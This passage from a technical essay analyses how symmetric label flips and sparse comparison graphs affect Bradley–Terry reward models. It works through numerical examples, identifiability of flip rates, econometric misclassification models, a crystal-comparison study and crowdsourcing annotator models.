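This is the same straight line for every response, and it slopes upwards when ε is below 1/2, so flips don't change the order of the win totals. Without flips, W_i + 1/2 is the sum of σ(true reward of i − true reward of j) over all n responses, which increases with the true reward of i. The responses therefore have the same order by fitted score, recorded wins, expected wins without flips and true reward.

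The equation linking scores to wins is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, a paper on ranking sports teams, calls it a familiar result that the model ranks teams in the order of their win–loss records when the schedule is balanced. In voting theory, a candidate's average win rate against the others is its Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on uniformly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda counts, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a short proof from the same condition on the scores.

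The table shows an example with four responses and a flip rate of 10%. Each response has three comparisons per round, so W̃ = 0.3 + 0.8W. C's fitted reward is set to zero.

| Response | True reward | Wins per round, no flips | Wins per round, 10% flips | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.70 | 2.46 | 3.00 |
| B | 5 | 2.19 | 2.05 | 2.41 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0 |

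Label flips move wins from the two best responses to the two worst. The fitted rewards span half the range of the true rewards, but the ranking is unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average win rate whenever both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, even if some responses are far more common than others. The average win rate is then measured against a random draw from that distribution, and flipping labels again transforms it by an increasing linear function, which preserves the ranking. Sampling two answers to a prompt independently from one language model meets this condition, but always comparing a new model's answers with an older model's does not.

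The first part of the proof does not depend on how the labels were produced, so it also applies when labellers disagree, but in that case ranking by win rate may give an order that nobody wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them prefer other information to details about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority badly, because every win counts equally regardless of how much it matters to the student. Symmetric flips do not cause this problem, because they affect every comparison at the same rate and preserve the order of the win rates.

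### A reversal on a sparse comparison graph

Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of work, since 100 responses already form 4,950 pairs. Fang and colleagues note that theorists of large data sets usually assume a sparse but connected comparison graph. In a connected graph, a chain of comparisons links any two responses, which is necessary for placing all the responses on a common scale.

With the same four responses and 10% flips, the ranking of A and B reverses if labellers compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The true gaps are 6 between A and C, 2.5 between B and D, and 2.5 between D and C, so A is 1 above B. These comparisons form a chain without loops, so the gaps implied by the noisy labels cannot conflict and the model can match each one exactly. The noise shrinks the gap of 6 to 2.18 and each gap of 2.5 to 1.65. The model therefore places A 2.18 above C and B 3.31 above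 C, which puts B ahead of A by 1.13.

More labels of the same kind would not correct this error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is already zero, and the model ranks every compared pair correctly. Checking the model against new labels for the same pairs would not reveal the error either, because it concerns only A and B, which labellers never compared with each other.

The order reverses because flips limit the fitted gap of each comparison separately. A's fitted lead over C comes from one comparison, so it cannot exceed 2.20 however good A is. B's lead is the sum of two comparisons, each with its own limit. In an extreme case, a response that is 3 better than C through a chain of six steps of 0.5 gets a fitted lead of 2.38, while a response that is 40 better but was compared only with C gets 2.20. A higher labeller temperature would not cause such reversals, because it keeps the gaps additive.

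A much lower flip rate can still reverse the ranking. With 1% flips, the fitted rewards are 4.38 for A and 4.77 for B. A ranks above B only when the flip rate is below about 0.5%. An engineer who knows the flip rate could avoid the reversal and recover the true gaps of 6, 2.5 and 2.5 by fitting the flip equation instead of the plain Bradley–Terry model.

Direct comparisons between A and B are another remedy. If labellers compare A with B as often as they make each of the other three comparisons, the best fit correctly ranks A above B, with rewards 3.07 and 2.55 above C's. In this example, 23 comparisons of A with B for every 100 of each other kind are just enough to give the correct order. With fewer, the fitted model still ranks B above A, even though most of the recorded labels for that pair favour A. Flips preserve the majority on every pair, but the fitted rewards may contradict the majority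 on a pair that labellers seldom compare.

A third option is to build the graph from close pairs. At a 10% flip rate, every gap of 0.5 or less shrinks by between 20.0% and 20.6%. If two responses' leads over C are each measured through a chain of upward steps of 0.5 or less, the responses can swap places only when their true leads differ by less than 1%. Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. However, close pairs need more labels to establish which response is better.

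### Rewards built from features

Preference data for language models are often sparser than this chain. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used data sets. Anthropic HH has two responses per prompt. UltraFeedback Binarized began with four and kept two, which is one of six possible pairs. A model can rank other responses to these prompts only by generalising from features that responses share, such as accuracy, length or tone.

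The simplest model of this kind is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Halpern and colleagues note that it corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model as a reward model. If flipped labels reduced all the weights by the same proportion, every ranking would stay the same and only the scale of the rewards would change.

The weights all shrink by the same factor provided that, among pairs with the same true gap, the average difference in each feature is a fixed multiple of that gap. This holds, for example, when the differences between responses follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero.

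The argument compares any candidate set of weights with a multiple of the true ones. Among pairs with a true gap of s, the candidate's predicted gaps may vary, but under the condition they average c·s, where c is the same for every s. These pairs all have the same observed preference rate, because it depends only on the true gap and the flip rate. The loss for each of them is therefore the same convex function of the predicted gap (its graph curves upwards), so predicting c·s for every pair gives an average loss no higher than the candidate's. Multiplying every true weight by c produces exactly those predictions, so no set of weights can do better than the best multiple of the true ones. For instance, if the true gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and 10% of labels are flipped, the best multiple is about 0.64.

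Features of text often violate this condition. Suppose that avoiding a serious factual error is worth 4 units of reward and each worked example is worth 0.5. Some pairs differ only in whether one answer contains the error, and the rest differ only by one worked example. At a flip rate of 10%, the model learns weights of 2.05 for avoiding the error and 0.40 for each example, a ratio of about 5.2 to 1 instead of the true 8 to 1.

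The change in the ratio of the two weights can reverse a ranking. An accurate answer without examples has a true reward of 4, and an answer with the error and six examples has a true reward of 3. The model gives them 2.05 and 2.38, so it ranks the worse answer higher, even though both weights have the right sign and it predicts every kind of pair in its training data perfectly.

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, explain the general problem using straight lines fitted to curved relationships. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover, whereas for a straight relationship it is the same wherever the data lie. In their example, an analyst fits separate lines for men and women to data on education and income. Even if a single curve describes both groups, the two lines can have different slopes because the groups have different levels of education,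 and the analyst may wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for men and women.

A reward model fitted to labels that are sometimes flipped has the same problem, because it treats the log-odds of the labels as a linear function of the true gap when the function is curved. Two companies whose labellers make errors at the same rate could therefore train reward models that learn different trade-offs between accuracy and examples, only because one company compared answers that differed more in accuracy.

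Shared weights also invalidate the proof for equal comparisons, which relies on adjusting each response's score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier work, in which a linear reward model can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers, even when every annotator compares every pair. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and it may fit most of them better by getting a unanimous pair wrong. Disagreement on the other pairs causes this failure without any flipped labels, but the case still shows that equal comparisons do not guarantee the order once the reward function is restricted.

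### A rank-preservation theorem

Nishimori and colleagues state a theorem that seems to rule out the reversals on sparse graphs. They treat reward modelling as classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses the label favours. A loss function is classification-calibrated if minimising it makes a model predict the majority label in each case, provided the model can fit each case separately. The logistic loss used for Bradley–Terry models has this property.

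The theorem assumes that a majority prefers whichever response has the higher true reward, and that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Under these assumptions, a reward function that minimises a classification-calibrated loss is rank-preserving, meaning that it puts any two responses with different true rewards in the right order. Labels with symmetric flips satisfy the first assumption. The chain of four responses violates the second, because nobody compares A with B, A with D or B with C.

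The example satisfies both assumptions if labellers also make one comparison of each missing kind for every 100 comparisons of each kind in the chain. With unlimited data in these proportions, the best fit places A 2.25 and B 3.22 above C. The order is still wrong, so the theorem as stated cannot hold for the logistic loss.

The proof relies on a known result about classifiers that if a model's average loss approaches its minimum, its error rate approaches its minimum too. In that result, the minimum loss is found by choosing the best prediction for each pair separately. Nishimori and colleagues instead define it as the lowest loss that any reward function can reach, and a reward function's predictions have to be differences between scores. The two minimums are equal only if a single reward function can match, or come arbitrarily close to, the best prediction on every pair at once. When labels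 follow the Bradley–Terry model without flips, the true reward function does this and the theorem holds. With flips, the best predictions are the fitted gaps, which do not add up as score differences must.

The theorem does hold for the sigmoid and ramp losses, which Nishimori and colleagues chose for their language model experiments. Both are symmetric, meaning that the losses at z and −z add up to the same constant for every z, where z is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The sigmoid loss is σ(−z). The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat outside that range. Symmetric flips multiply the average of such a loss by 1−2ε and add a constant, so they do not change which reward function minimizes it.

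Neither loss requires a specific finite gap for one pair that could conflict with the gaps required for other pairs. When most labels favour the first response, the ramp loss reaches its minimum at any gap of 1 or more, and the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Multiplying all the true rewards by a large enough number therefore minimises the ramp loss on every pair at once, and brings the sigmoid loss on every pair as close as desired to its lower limit.

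The same argument fails for a third symmetric loss, the unhinged loss 1 − z, because it has no lower limit. A model can keep reducing its average loss by widening the reward gaps on common pairs, even while it ranks a rare pair wrongly.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid and ramp losses, preserve the order of responses despite label noise but do not recover the size of the rewards. The order is guaranteed only with unlimited data and a reward function flexible enough to rank every response correctly. Because the sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, training may also not find the best reward function.

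## Can the flip rate be told apart from weak preference?

Suppose that 70% of the recorded labels for a pair favour the first response. Perhaps the preference is weak and three judgements in ten really went the other way. Or perhaps every labeller preferred the first response and 30% of the labels flipped. Solving the flip equation for the true gap gives

Δ = log((p̃ − ε)/(1 − p̃ − ε)),

and with p̃ = 0.7 each flip rate up to 30% has a gap to go with it.

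| Flip rate ε | Judgements that truly favour the first response | True gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 100% | unbounded |

All four rows predict that 70% of labels favour the first response, so they have the same average loss, 0.611. With a million more labels for this pair, we could estimate the 70% very precisely but still couldn't tell which row is correct, so the flip rate is not identifiable from a single pair.

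A second pair helps a little if both pairs have the same flip rate ε. If the second pair splits 95/5, ε can be at most 5%, because each side gets at least a share ε of the labels. The reward gap of the 70/30 pair must then lie between 0.85 and 0.96, but the gap of the 95/5 pair could still be any value from 2.94 upwards.

### A bound that holds for any curve

The table relies on the Bradley–Terry model to turn preference probabilities into gaps. Suppose we don't trust the logistic curve, and assume only that the probability of preferring a response rises with its reward gap and that swapping the two responses swaps the probabilities. Pick any flip rate between zero and the smallest minority share found on any pair. Subtracting its effect from the recorded rates gives

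p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is a valid probability for every pair. It also rises with p̃, so if the recorded rates rise with the true gap, these corrected rates do too, and some increasing curve fits them. The data therefore give only an upper bound: ε is at most the smallest minority share of any pair.

In the earlier example of three responses with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a flip rate of 10%, the recorded shares are 68.5%, 68.5% and 80.5%, so the flip rate could be anything up to 19.5%. A pair with a gap of 5 would lower the bound to 10.5%. The bound approaches the true flip rate if the data include pairs so lopsided that nobody would sincerely choose the worse response. But a flip rate of zero is always possible, because a curve that levels off at 90% could also mean that one judgement in ten sincerely favours the worse response, however bad it is.

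The bound is also easy to misuse with small samples. If the true minority share on a pair is 10% and labellers compare it 20 times, there is a 12% chance that all 20 labels agree. Among 100 such pairs, about 12 would be unanimous, and an analyst who used the smallest observed minority share as the bound would conclude that no labels flip. When each pair has only one label, the observed minority share is always zero.

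Testing for violations of stochastic transitivity gives no information about the flip rate ε. Stochastic transitivity requires that if most labels favour A over B and most favour B over C, then most favour A over C. Symmetric flips change neither the sign of a preference margin nor the order of the margins' sizes, so they leave this requirement and its strong version intact. A data set with a 40% flip rate would therefore pass the test as well as one with no flips.

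### What the logistic curve adds

If the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, the flip rate can be told apart from weak preference. The true log-odds then sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, but the log-odds of the noisy labels do not, and how far their sum is from zero determines the flip rate.

For three responses there is an explicit solution. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the recorded margins of A over B, B over C and A over C, each written as a fraction. Under the flip equation each margin equals 1−2ε times tanh(Δ/2) for its true gap. The third gap is the sum of the first two, and the hyperbolic tangent of a sum is

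tanh(x + y) = (tanh x + tanh y)/(1 + tanh x tanh y).

Substituting the margins and rearranging gives

(1 − 2ε)² = m₁m₂m₃/(m₁ + m₂ − m₃).

In the example, the margins are 0.3697, 0.3697 and 0.6093, so the right-hand side is 0.64. Taking the positive square root gives 1−2ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the correct value. The negative root would give ε = 0.9, which the assumption that ε is below 1/2 rules out.

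The comparisons must form a closed loop. If labellers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, there are two recorded rates and three unknowns, and any flip rate up to the smaller minority share fits perfectly. Longer chains have the same problem. The Anthropic HH data have two responses per prompt, so they contain no loops within a prompt. A loop is also useless if two of its three responses are equally good, because the formula then reduces to 0/0.

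Even when the formula has a solution, small errors in the recorded rates change the estimated flip rate a great deal. If the recorded share for A over C were 81.5% instead of 80.5%, the estimate would be about 6%. At 79.5%, it would be about 13%. If the share were a little over two points too high, the estimate would fall to zero, and if it were higher still, the estimate would be negative.

### How many comparisons the test needs

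How much data would show that the log-odds fail to add up? Suppose the test may raise a false alarm in 5% of data sets without flips, and should detect flips 80% of the time when they are present. The discrepancy then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The log-odds estimated from n comparisons have a variance of about 1/(n p̃(1−p̃)), and the variance of the discrepancy is the sum of three such terms. For gaps of 1, 1 and 2 this sum is 15.6/n and the discrepancy is 0.137, so

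n ≈ 2.8² × 15.6/0.137² ≈ 6,500

comparisons of each pair. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger gaps, with a flip rate of 10% throughout.

| True gaps | Amount by which the fitted gaps fail to add up | Comparisons needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.018 | 320,000 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.137 | 6,500 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0.784 | 290 |

For the closest three responses, the test would take nearly a million labels. These numbers are only for detecting that some labels flip, not for estimating the flip rate. With 6,500 comparisons of each pair in the middle row, the estimated rate still has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

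The steep dependence on the gap comes from the shape of the fitted gap near a tie. Expanding tanh and artanh in the fitted-gap formula up to the third power gives

Δ̃ ≈ (1−2ε)Δ − (1−2ε)ε(1−ε)Δ³/3.

The first term looks exactly like a change of temperature, and only the cubic term breaks additivity. For true gaps a, b and a + b, the cubic terms leave a discrepancy of about

ε(1−ε)(1−2ε) × ab(a + b).

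With ε = 0.1, the factor in front is 0.072. For a = b = 0.5 the discrepancy is 0.018, which matches the table. For a = b = 1 it is 0.144, slightly more than the exact value because higher powers begin to matter. Halving every gap cuts the discrepancy to about an eighth. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the discrepancy, so it should rise by a factor of about 64. The actual factor between the first two rows is 49, partly because log-odds are a little easier to estimate on close pairs.

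Rare flips are also hard to detect, because the discrepancy is roughly proportional to the flip rate ε when ε is small. With reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, detecting a 5% flip rate takes about 16,000 comparisons of each pair, and detecting a 1% flip rate takes about 260,000.

An analyst can pool evidence from many prompts if the flip rate is the same for all of them. A hundred triangles with 65 comparisons per pair are about as informative as one triangle with 6,500 per pair. Pooling doesn't work with only one label per pair, because the log-odds estimated from a single label are infinite. With so few labels, the analyst needs a model that links the rewards of different responses.

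### When the curve is only nearly right

All of this assumes that the log-odds would add up if there were no flips. If labellers' impressions have normal disturbances instead of Gumbel ones, preference probabilities follow the normal cumulative curve, which looks almost the same as the logistic. If the scale is chosen so that a gap of 1 again gives a 73.1% preference, a gap of 2 gives 89.1% instead of the logistic 88.1%. With a true flip rate of 10%, the triangle formula then returns 6.6%, so a difference of one percentage point between the curves is enough to lower the estimate by a third. With no flips, the formula returns −4%.

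The formula can also err in the other direction and overestimate the flip rate. Suppose half the labels come from careful labellers with a temperature of 0.5, half come from less careful ones with a temperature of 2, and no labels flip. The better response then wins 75.2% of the combined labels on pairs with a gap of 1 and 85.7% on pairs with a gap of 2. Putting these rates into the formula gives a flip rate of 10.8%. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but their average does not, and the formula counts the whole discrepancy as flips.

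A fourth response helps somewhat because it allows a test of the flip model. Four responses have six pairwise rates, but the model has only four free parameters (three gaps and a flip rate), which leaves two constraints for the test. Suppose that in the mixed group a fourth response, D, is 1 worse than C. The flip model fitted to the first three responses predicts that A wins 88.4% of its comparisons with D, but A actually wins 90.8%. A few thousand comparisons are enough to detect a difference of this size. The difference would be much smaller if the responses were closer together, for the same reason as before.

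### Known and unknown curves in econometrics

Economists worked through this problem for surveys in the 1990s. Instead of a loop of comparisons, they use explanatory variables with fixed weights. In the 1998 model of Hausman and colleagues, the probability of a recorded "yes" is

α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)F(x),

where α₀ is the chance that a true "no" becomes a "yes", α₁ is the chance of the reverse error, F is a known curve and x is a weighted sum of the explanatory variables. Maximum likelihood then recovers the weights and both error rates from a large enough sample, provided that α₀ + α₁ is less than 1. The condition is needed because a logistic or normal curve fits the recorded data equally well if one reverses the sign of every weight, replaces α₀ with 1 − α₁ and replaces α₁ with 1 − α₀. Only one of the two solutions has error rates that sum to less than 1.

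A reward built from features works in the same way. Suppose each worked example in an answer adds 0.5 to its reward. Two extra examples then give a gap of 1, and four give a gap of 2, so the recorded shares of 68.5% and 80.5% determine the flip rate even if labellers never compare the same response twice. This only works if each example adds the same amount. If the third and fourth examples are worth less than the first two, log-odds that grow too slowly could reflect diminishing returns instead of flips. The two explanations are hard to separate when the reward model is a neural network that can learn diminishing returns.

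Hausman calls the assumption of a known curve strong. In the 1998 study of job changes, fitting a normal curve gave error rates of 6% for people who had not changed jobs and 31% for those who had. Both estimates were very precise, and allowing for the errors changed many of the other coefficients substantially. A semiparametric estimate, which does not assume a particular curve, gave similar error rates. Hausman takes this as a sign that the simpler method of assuming a curve may be reasonable in many applications. The agreement is good evidence for that data set, but it can't show that the logistic curve describes people who compare chatbot answers.

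Even a correct curve doesn't help much if the data cover only its middle. Chatterjee and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that estimates from error-prone data alone may have a serious identifiability problem when few cases have a true probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Between those values, where the curve is nearly straight, the data determine only the product of its slope and the factor 1 − α₀ − α₁. They also found that adding a subsample of verified responses to the likelihood did not always solve the problem. The estimated error rates were often nonsensical even in quite large samples, so they estimate those rates from the verified subsample alone.

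Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proves that the model can be identified without knowing the curve, even if the error rates depend in unknown ways on the explanatory variables. Some restriction is still necessary, because error rates that could vary freely with everything would fit any pattern of labels. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, call Lewbel's regularity conditions strong. They also cite his remark that estimation in this general case is unlikely to be practical, because it involves derivatives of the curve up to third order and repeated nonparametric regressions.

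If a continuous feature v, perhaps the length of an answer, shifts the true preference but not the error rates, the first and second derivatives of the recorded rate with respect to v both contain the factor 1 − α₀ − α₁. Dividing one by the other removes it, leaving a ratio that depends only on the true gap. Comparing how this ratio changes with v and with another feature, which takes a third derivative, gives the weight of that feature relative to v. If the error rates are constant, as with symmetric flips, the ratio of the first derivatives with respect to the two features is enough to give the relative weight. Both methods recover the trade-offs between features but not the flip rate. To find the flip rate without knowing the curve, the analyst would still need pairs lopsided enough for the recorded rate to reach its ceiling, and would have to assume that the ceiling would be 100% without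 flips.

The other main assumption is that errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables and to anything else that affects the true answer. Denteh and Nguimkeu ran simulations in which misreporting was correlated with true participation in a programme, and most conventional estimators, including the 1998 one, performed badly. They also cite Meyer and Mittag's conclusion that a correction that assumes random errors can make estimates substantively worse if the errors are not random. More recent methods, such as the one in Guo, Yi and Wang (2026), *Addressing both variable selection and misclassified responses with parametric and semiparametric methods*, estimate the error rates from a verified subsample instead of relying on the shape of the curve.

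### A flip rate estimated from comparisons of crystals

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a flip rate for a Bradley–Terry reward model without verified labels. Experts compared pairs of crystals and chose the one with the flatter electronic band, meaning the one whose electron energy varies less with momentum. The researchers trained a neural network to learn a reward from these choices, then used it to guide a program that generates new crystals. They wanted to know whether mistaken labels could explain why the experts often disagreed with a simple numerical score for flatness.

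Their method first trains the reward network and a flip rate together on four fifths of the comparisons. It then freezes the network and computes the reward gap for each comparison in the held-out fifth. It multiplies these gaps by a common scale, the reciprocal of a temperature, and estimates the scale and the flip rate together from the held-out labels. Using held-out labels is essential because the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the flipped ones, so a flip rate estimated from those labels would be too low.

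Fixing the relative sizes of the gaps in advance leaves only two unknowns, the scale and the flip rate, but they can still be confused. If the network ranks nearly all held-out pairs in agreement with their labels, the best fit may be an infinite scale with every remaining disagreement counted as a flip, as in the last row of the 70/30 table. Okabe and colleagues prevent the infinite scale with a prior that keeps the scale near a preset value. They also use a prior on the flip rate that has a mean of 10% and favours values close to zero.

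The statistical method follows Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, which estimates the share of contaminated observations without modelling the contamination. This general approach works only when the clean model assigns low probability to contaminated observations. In one version, the estimated share with unlimited data is the true share multiplied by 1 − ρ/C, where C is the average of the model's probabilities, raised to a small power, over clean observations, and ρ is the same average over contaminated ones. For flipped labels with a known gap and a power of 0.3, the estimate is only 13% of the true flip rate at a gap of 1 and 77% at a gap of 5, because a flipped label is not improbable when the pair is close. Okabe and colleagues avoid this bias by putting the flip equation into the model, but they note that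 pairs near a tie still carry no information about the flip rate.

To check the method, they took 2,714 comparisons labelled by the flatness score and flipped a known share of the labels at random.

| Injected flip rate | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.8% |

The 95% intervals contained the true flip rate at all three nonzero rates. The estimate at zero could not be exactly right, because the method allows only positive flip rates. The estimates increase with the true rate, but the one at 20% is too high by almost 8 percentage points. Using that estimate to undo the shrinkage would give gaps that are much too large.

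The check is also easier than the problem with human labels. Before the flips were injected, the score decided every comparison, so a given pair would always have received the same label. Weak preferences played no part in the labels, and only the network's uncertainty about pairs it had not seen could resemble them. The results show that the method can find flips added to a fixed rule, but not that it can separate flips from the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model predicts on close pairs.

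A second set of labels also came from a fixed rule, this time based on a computed property of crystal vibrations. Without injected flips, the estimated flip rate on 6,662 held-out pairs was 0.9%. The reward network for this property had misordered 5.4% of held-out pairs, so the method seems to have correctly attributed most of these mistakes to small gaps. When the researchers injected flips at rates between 5% and 30%, the estimate rose by 0.85 points for each added point on small crystals (plausible range 0.54 to 1.16) and by 0.995 on the full database.

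The method is much worse at finding the individual flipped labels. At each injected rate, Okabe and colleagues selected the most suspicious comparisons, taking as many as the estimated flip rate implied. At a flip rate of 5%, flips were 6.6 times as common among these comparisons as in a random selection, falling to 3.4 times at 10% and 1.9 times at 20%. Only about a third of the selected labels had therefore been flipped, and deleting them all would have removed roughly two accurate labels for each wrong one.

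The estimates depend heavily on the quality of the frozen gaps. When Okabe and colleagues replaced the reward differences with a noisier approximation that takes less compute, as is common in training image generators on preferences, the estimates for the same four data sets rose to 21%, 25%, 31% and 38%. An error in a gap can make an ordinary label appear to contradict a confident prediction, and the method then counts that label as a flip. The reported intervals also leave out uncertainty in the network and any correlation between comparisons that share a crystal.

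For the experts' 3,504 labels, the estimated flip rate is 5.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. A fitted gap would have a ceiling of 4.8 at the lower limit and 2.3 at the upper. About 21% of the experts' votes went against the flatness score, more than twice the upper limit, so Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts were applying a criterion of their own. With the noisier gaps, the estimate would have been 20%, and random mistakes would have seemed to explain nearly all of the disagreement.

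## What extra information separates error from weak preference?

The most direct way to find out how many labels are flipped is to give the same labellers some pairs with an obvious answer. If they get 10% of those wrong, and flip labels equally often on every pair, the flip rate is about 10%, and a pair where 70% of the labels favour one response has a true reward gap of 1.10. Repeated labels, labellers' identities and response times can also help. Each requires an assumption about how people form preferences or make mistakes, and the same data can give very different flip rates under different assumptions.

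### Repeated labels

Suppose two annotators label the same pair and each forms a fresh preference. Their labels are then independent, and each favours the first response with probability p̃, so they agree with probability

p̃² + (1−p̃)².

If a label favors the first response with probability p̃ = 0.7, two independent labels of the same pair agree 58% of the time, whether no labels are flipped or 30% are. Adding annotators doesn't reveal the flip rate, because for a given number of annotators, the distribution of labels favoring the first response depends only on p̃. Repeated labels do measure p̃ more precisely, which a test based on loops of comparisons needs.

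Now suppose that each pair has one correct answer, and that all annotators report it with independent errors at rate ε. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1−ε)² + ε².

At ε = 0.1 this is 82%, so the agreement rate reveals the error rate. If annotators have different error rates, three of them are enough. Let c₁₂ be the share of pairs on which annotators 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Because the errors are independent, c₁₂ = (1−2ε₁)(1−2ε₂), and therefore

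(1−2ε₁)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 86% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81. The first annotator's error rate is then 5%, and the same calculation gives 10% and 20% for the other two. This method requires no reward model or known answers, but it assumes that the annotators are usually right, because error rates of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce the same agreement.

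This is a special case of the model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. The general model gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer. With three annotators and two possible answers, there are eight possible label patterns, and their frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: six error rates and the share of pairs on which the first response is better. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the three pairwise covariances and one three-way moment determine that share, except that they cannot distinguish it from its complement. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the three annotators must label enough items in common, and each one's matrix of error probabilities must be invertible. With two answers, invertibility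 rules out an annotator whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independent errors, given the true answer, as the Dawid–Skene model's key assumption and calls the model a simplified version of reality. For preferences, the assumption of a single true answer is at least as doubtful. If annotators form fresh preferences, the model counts their sincere disagreement as error. With a true gap of 1 on every pair and a flip rate of 10%, two annotators agree 56.8% of the time, and the model returns an error rate of 31.5%. This is the share of labels that favour the worse response, and most of those labels are sincere preferences rather than flips.

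If half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 4, the estimate is 19.8%, which matches neither the 10% flip rate nor the 21.5% of labels that favour the worse response. A fourth annotator would help expose the problem. The four labels would split two against two on 17.1% of pairs, more than the 15.1% the fitted model predicts, because annotators tend to disagree on the same close pairs.

GLAD, an extension of the model, allows for differences in item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a model in which annotator m labels item i correctly with probability σ(α_m β_i), where α_m is the annotator's ability and β_i is larger for easier items. If β_i is the size of the reward gap, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate temperature 1/α_m for each annotator. Allowing for difficulty therefore brings back the original problem. *Crowdsourcing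 via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether models with both difficulty and ability are identifiable.

A common shortcut is to collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority vote. This suits the Dawid–Skene model, but under fresh preferences it makes the estimated gaps too large. With a true gap of 1 and 10% flips, the majority of five labels favours the better response 81.6% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority votes learns a gap of 1.49. Training on one label per pair would give 0.78, and training on all five labels separately would give the same value more precisely.

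Asking the same person twice can be more informative. If preferences persist but misclicks are independent, a person with a 10% flip rate agrees with their own earlier label 82% of the time on every pair, however close. Two different people agree only 56.8% of the time at a reward gap of 1. Comparing these rates separates misclicks from differences between people. The comparison fails if people remember their first answer, which makes them look too consistent, or if they judge the pair anew each time, which makes weak preferences look like misclicks.

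### Annotator identities

If the data record who gave each label, a model can estimate a separate reliability for each annotator. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two ways to do this. The correctness-channel model gives annotator k the probability

q_k σ(Δ) + (1−q_k) σ(−Δ)

of preferring the first response. This is the flip equation with a separate flip rate, 1−q_k, for each person. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses this form. The trust-scaled model instead uses

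σ(α_k Δ),

where the trust α_k is the reciprocal of a temperature. An annotator with trust near zero answers almost at random, and one with negative trust systematically prefers the worse response.

One model explains each annotator's noise by label flips, and the other by temperature. They make almost the same predictions on close pairs and differ noticeably only on lopsided ones.

When two annotators label the same pairs many times, each model predicts that a different ratio stays constant across pairs. Under the correctness-channel model, the ratio of their preference margins is (1−2ε₂)/(1−2ε₁), even if the logistic curve is wrong. Under the trust-scaled model, the ratio of their log-odds is α₂/α₁. These ratios give the annotators' relative reliability but not its absolute level. A margin ratio of 0.8 could mean that the annotators flip 0% and 10% of labels, or 5% and 14%. To choose between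 these, an analyst needs either a known answer or a loop of comparisons together with an exact logistic curve.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that Crowd-BT adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by a fictitious, perfect worker (reliability 1). This stabilises the scores when comparisons are sparse, but it provides no evidence about how often real workers make mistakes.

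For the trust-scaled model, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the rewards and trusts only up to a common rescaling and sign, in addition to the usual arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Annotator k's log-odds equal α_kΔ, the annotator's trust times the reward gap, so doubling every gap and halving every trust leaves the log-odds unchanged. Suppose two annotators have log-odds of 1 and 0.5 on the same pair. The gap could be 1 with trusts of 1 and 0.5, or 2 with trusts of 0.5 and 0.25. It could also be −1 with trusts of −1 and −0.5, in which case both annotators usually prefer the worse response.

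The theorem has two overlap conditions, which apply to annotators whose trust is not zero:

- A chain of comparisons must link all the responses, though different annotators may supply different links.
- A chain of shared pairs must link all the annotators. Two annotators count as directly linked only if both labelled the same pair and its two responses have different true rewards.

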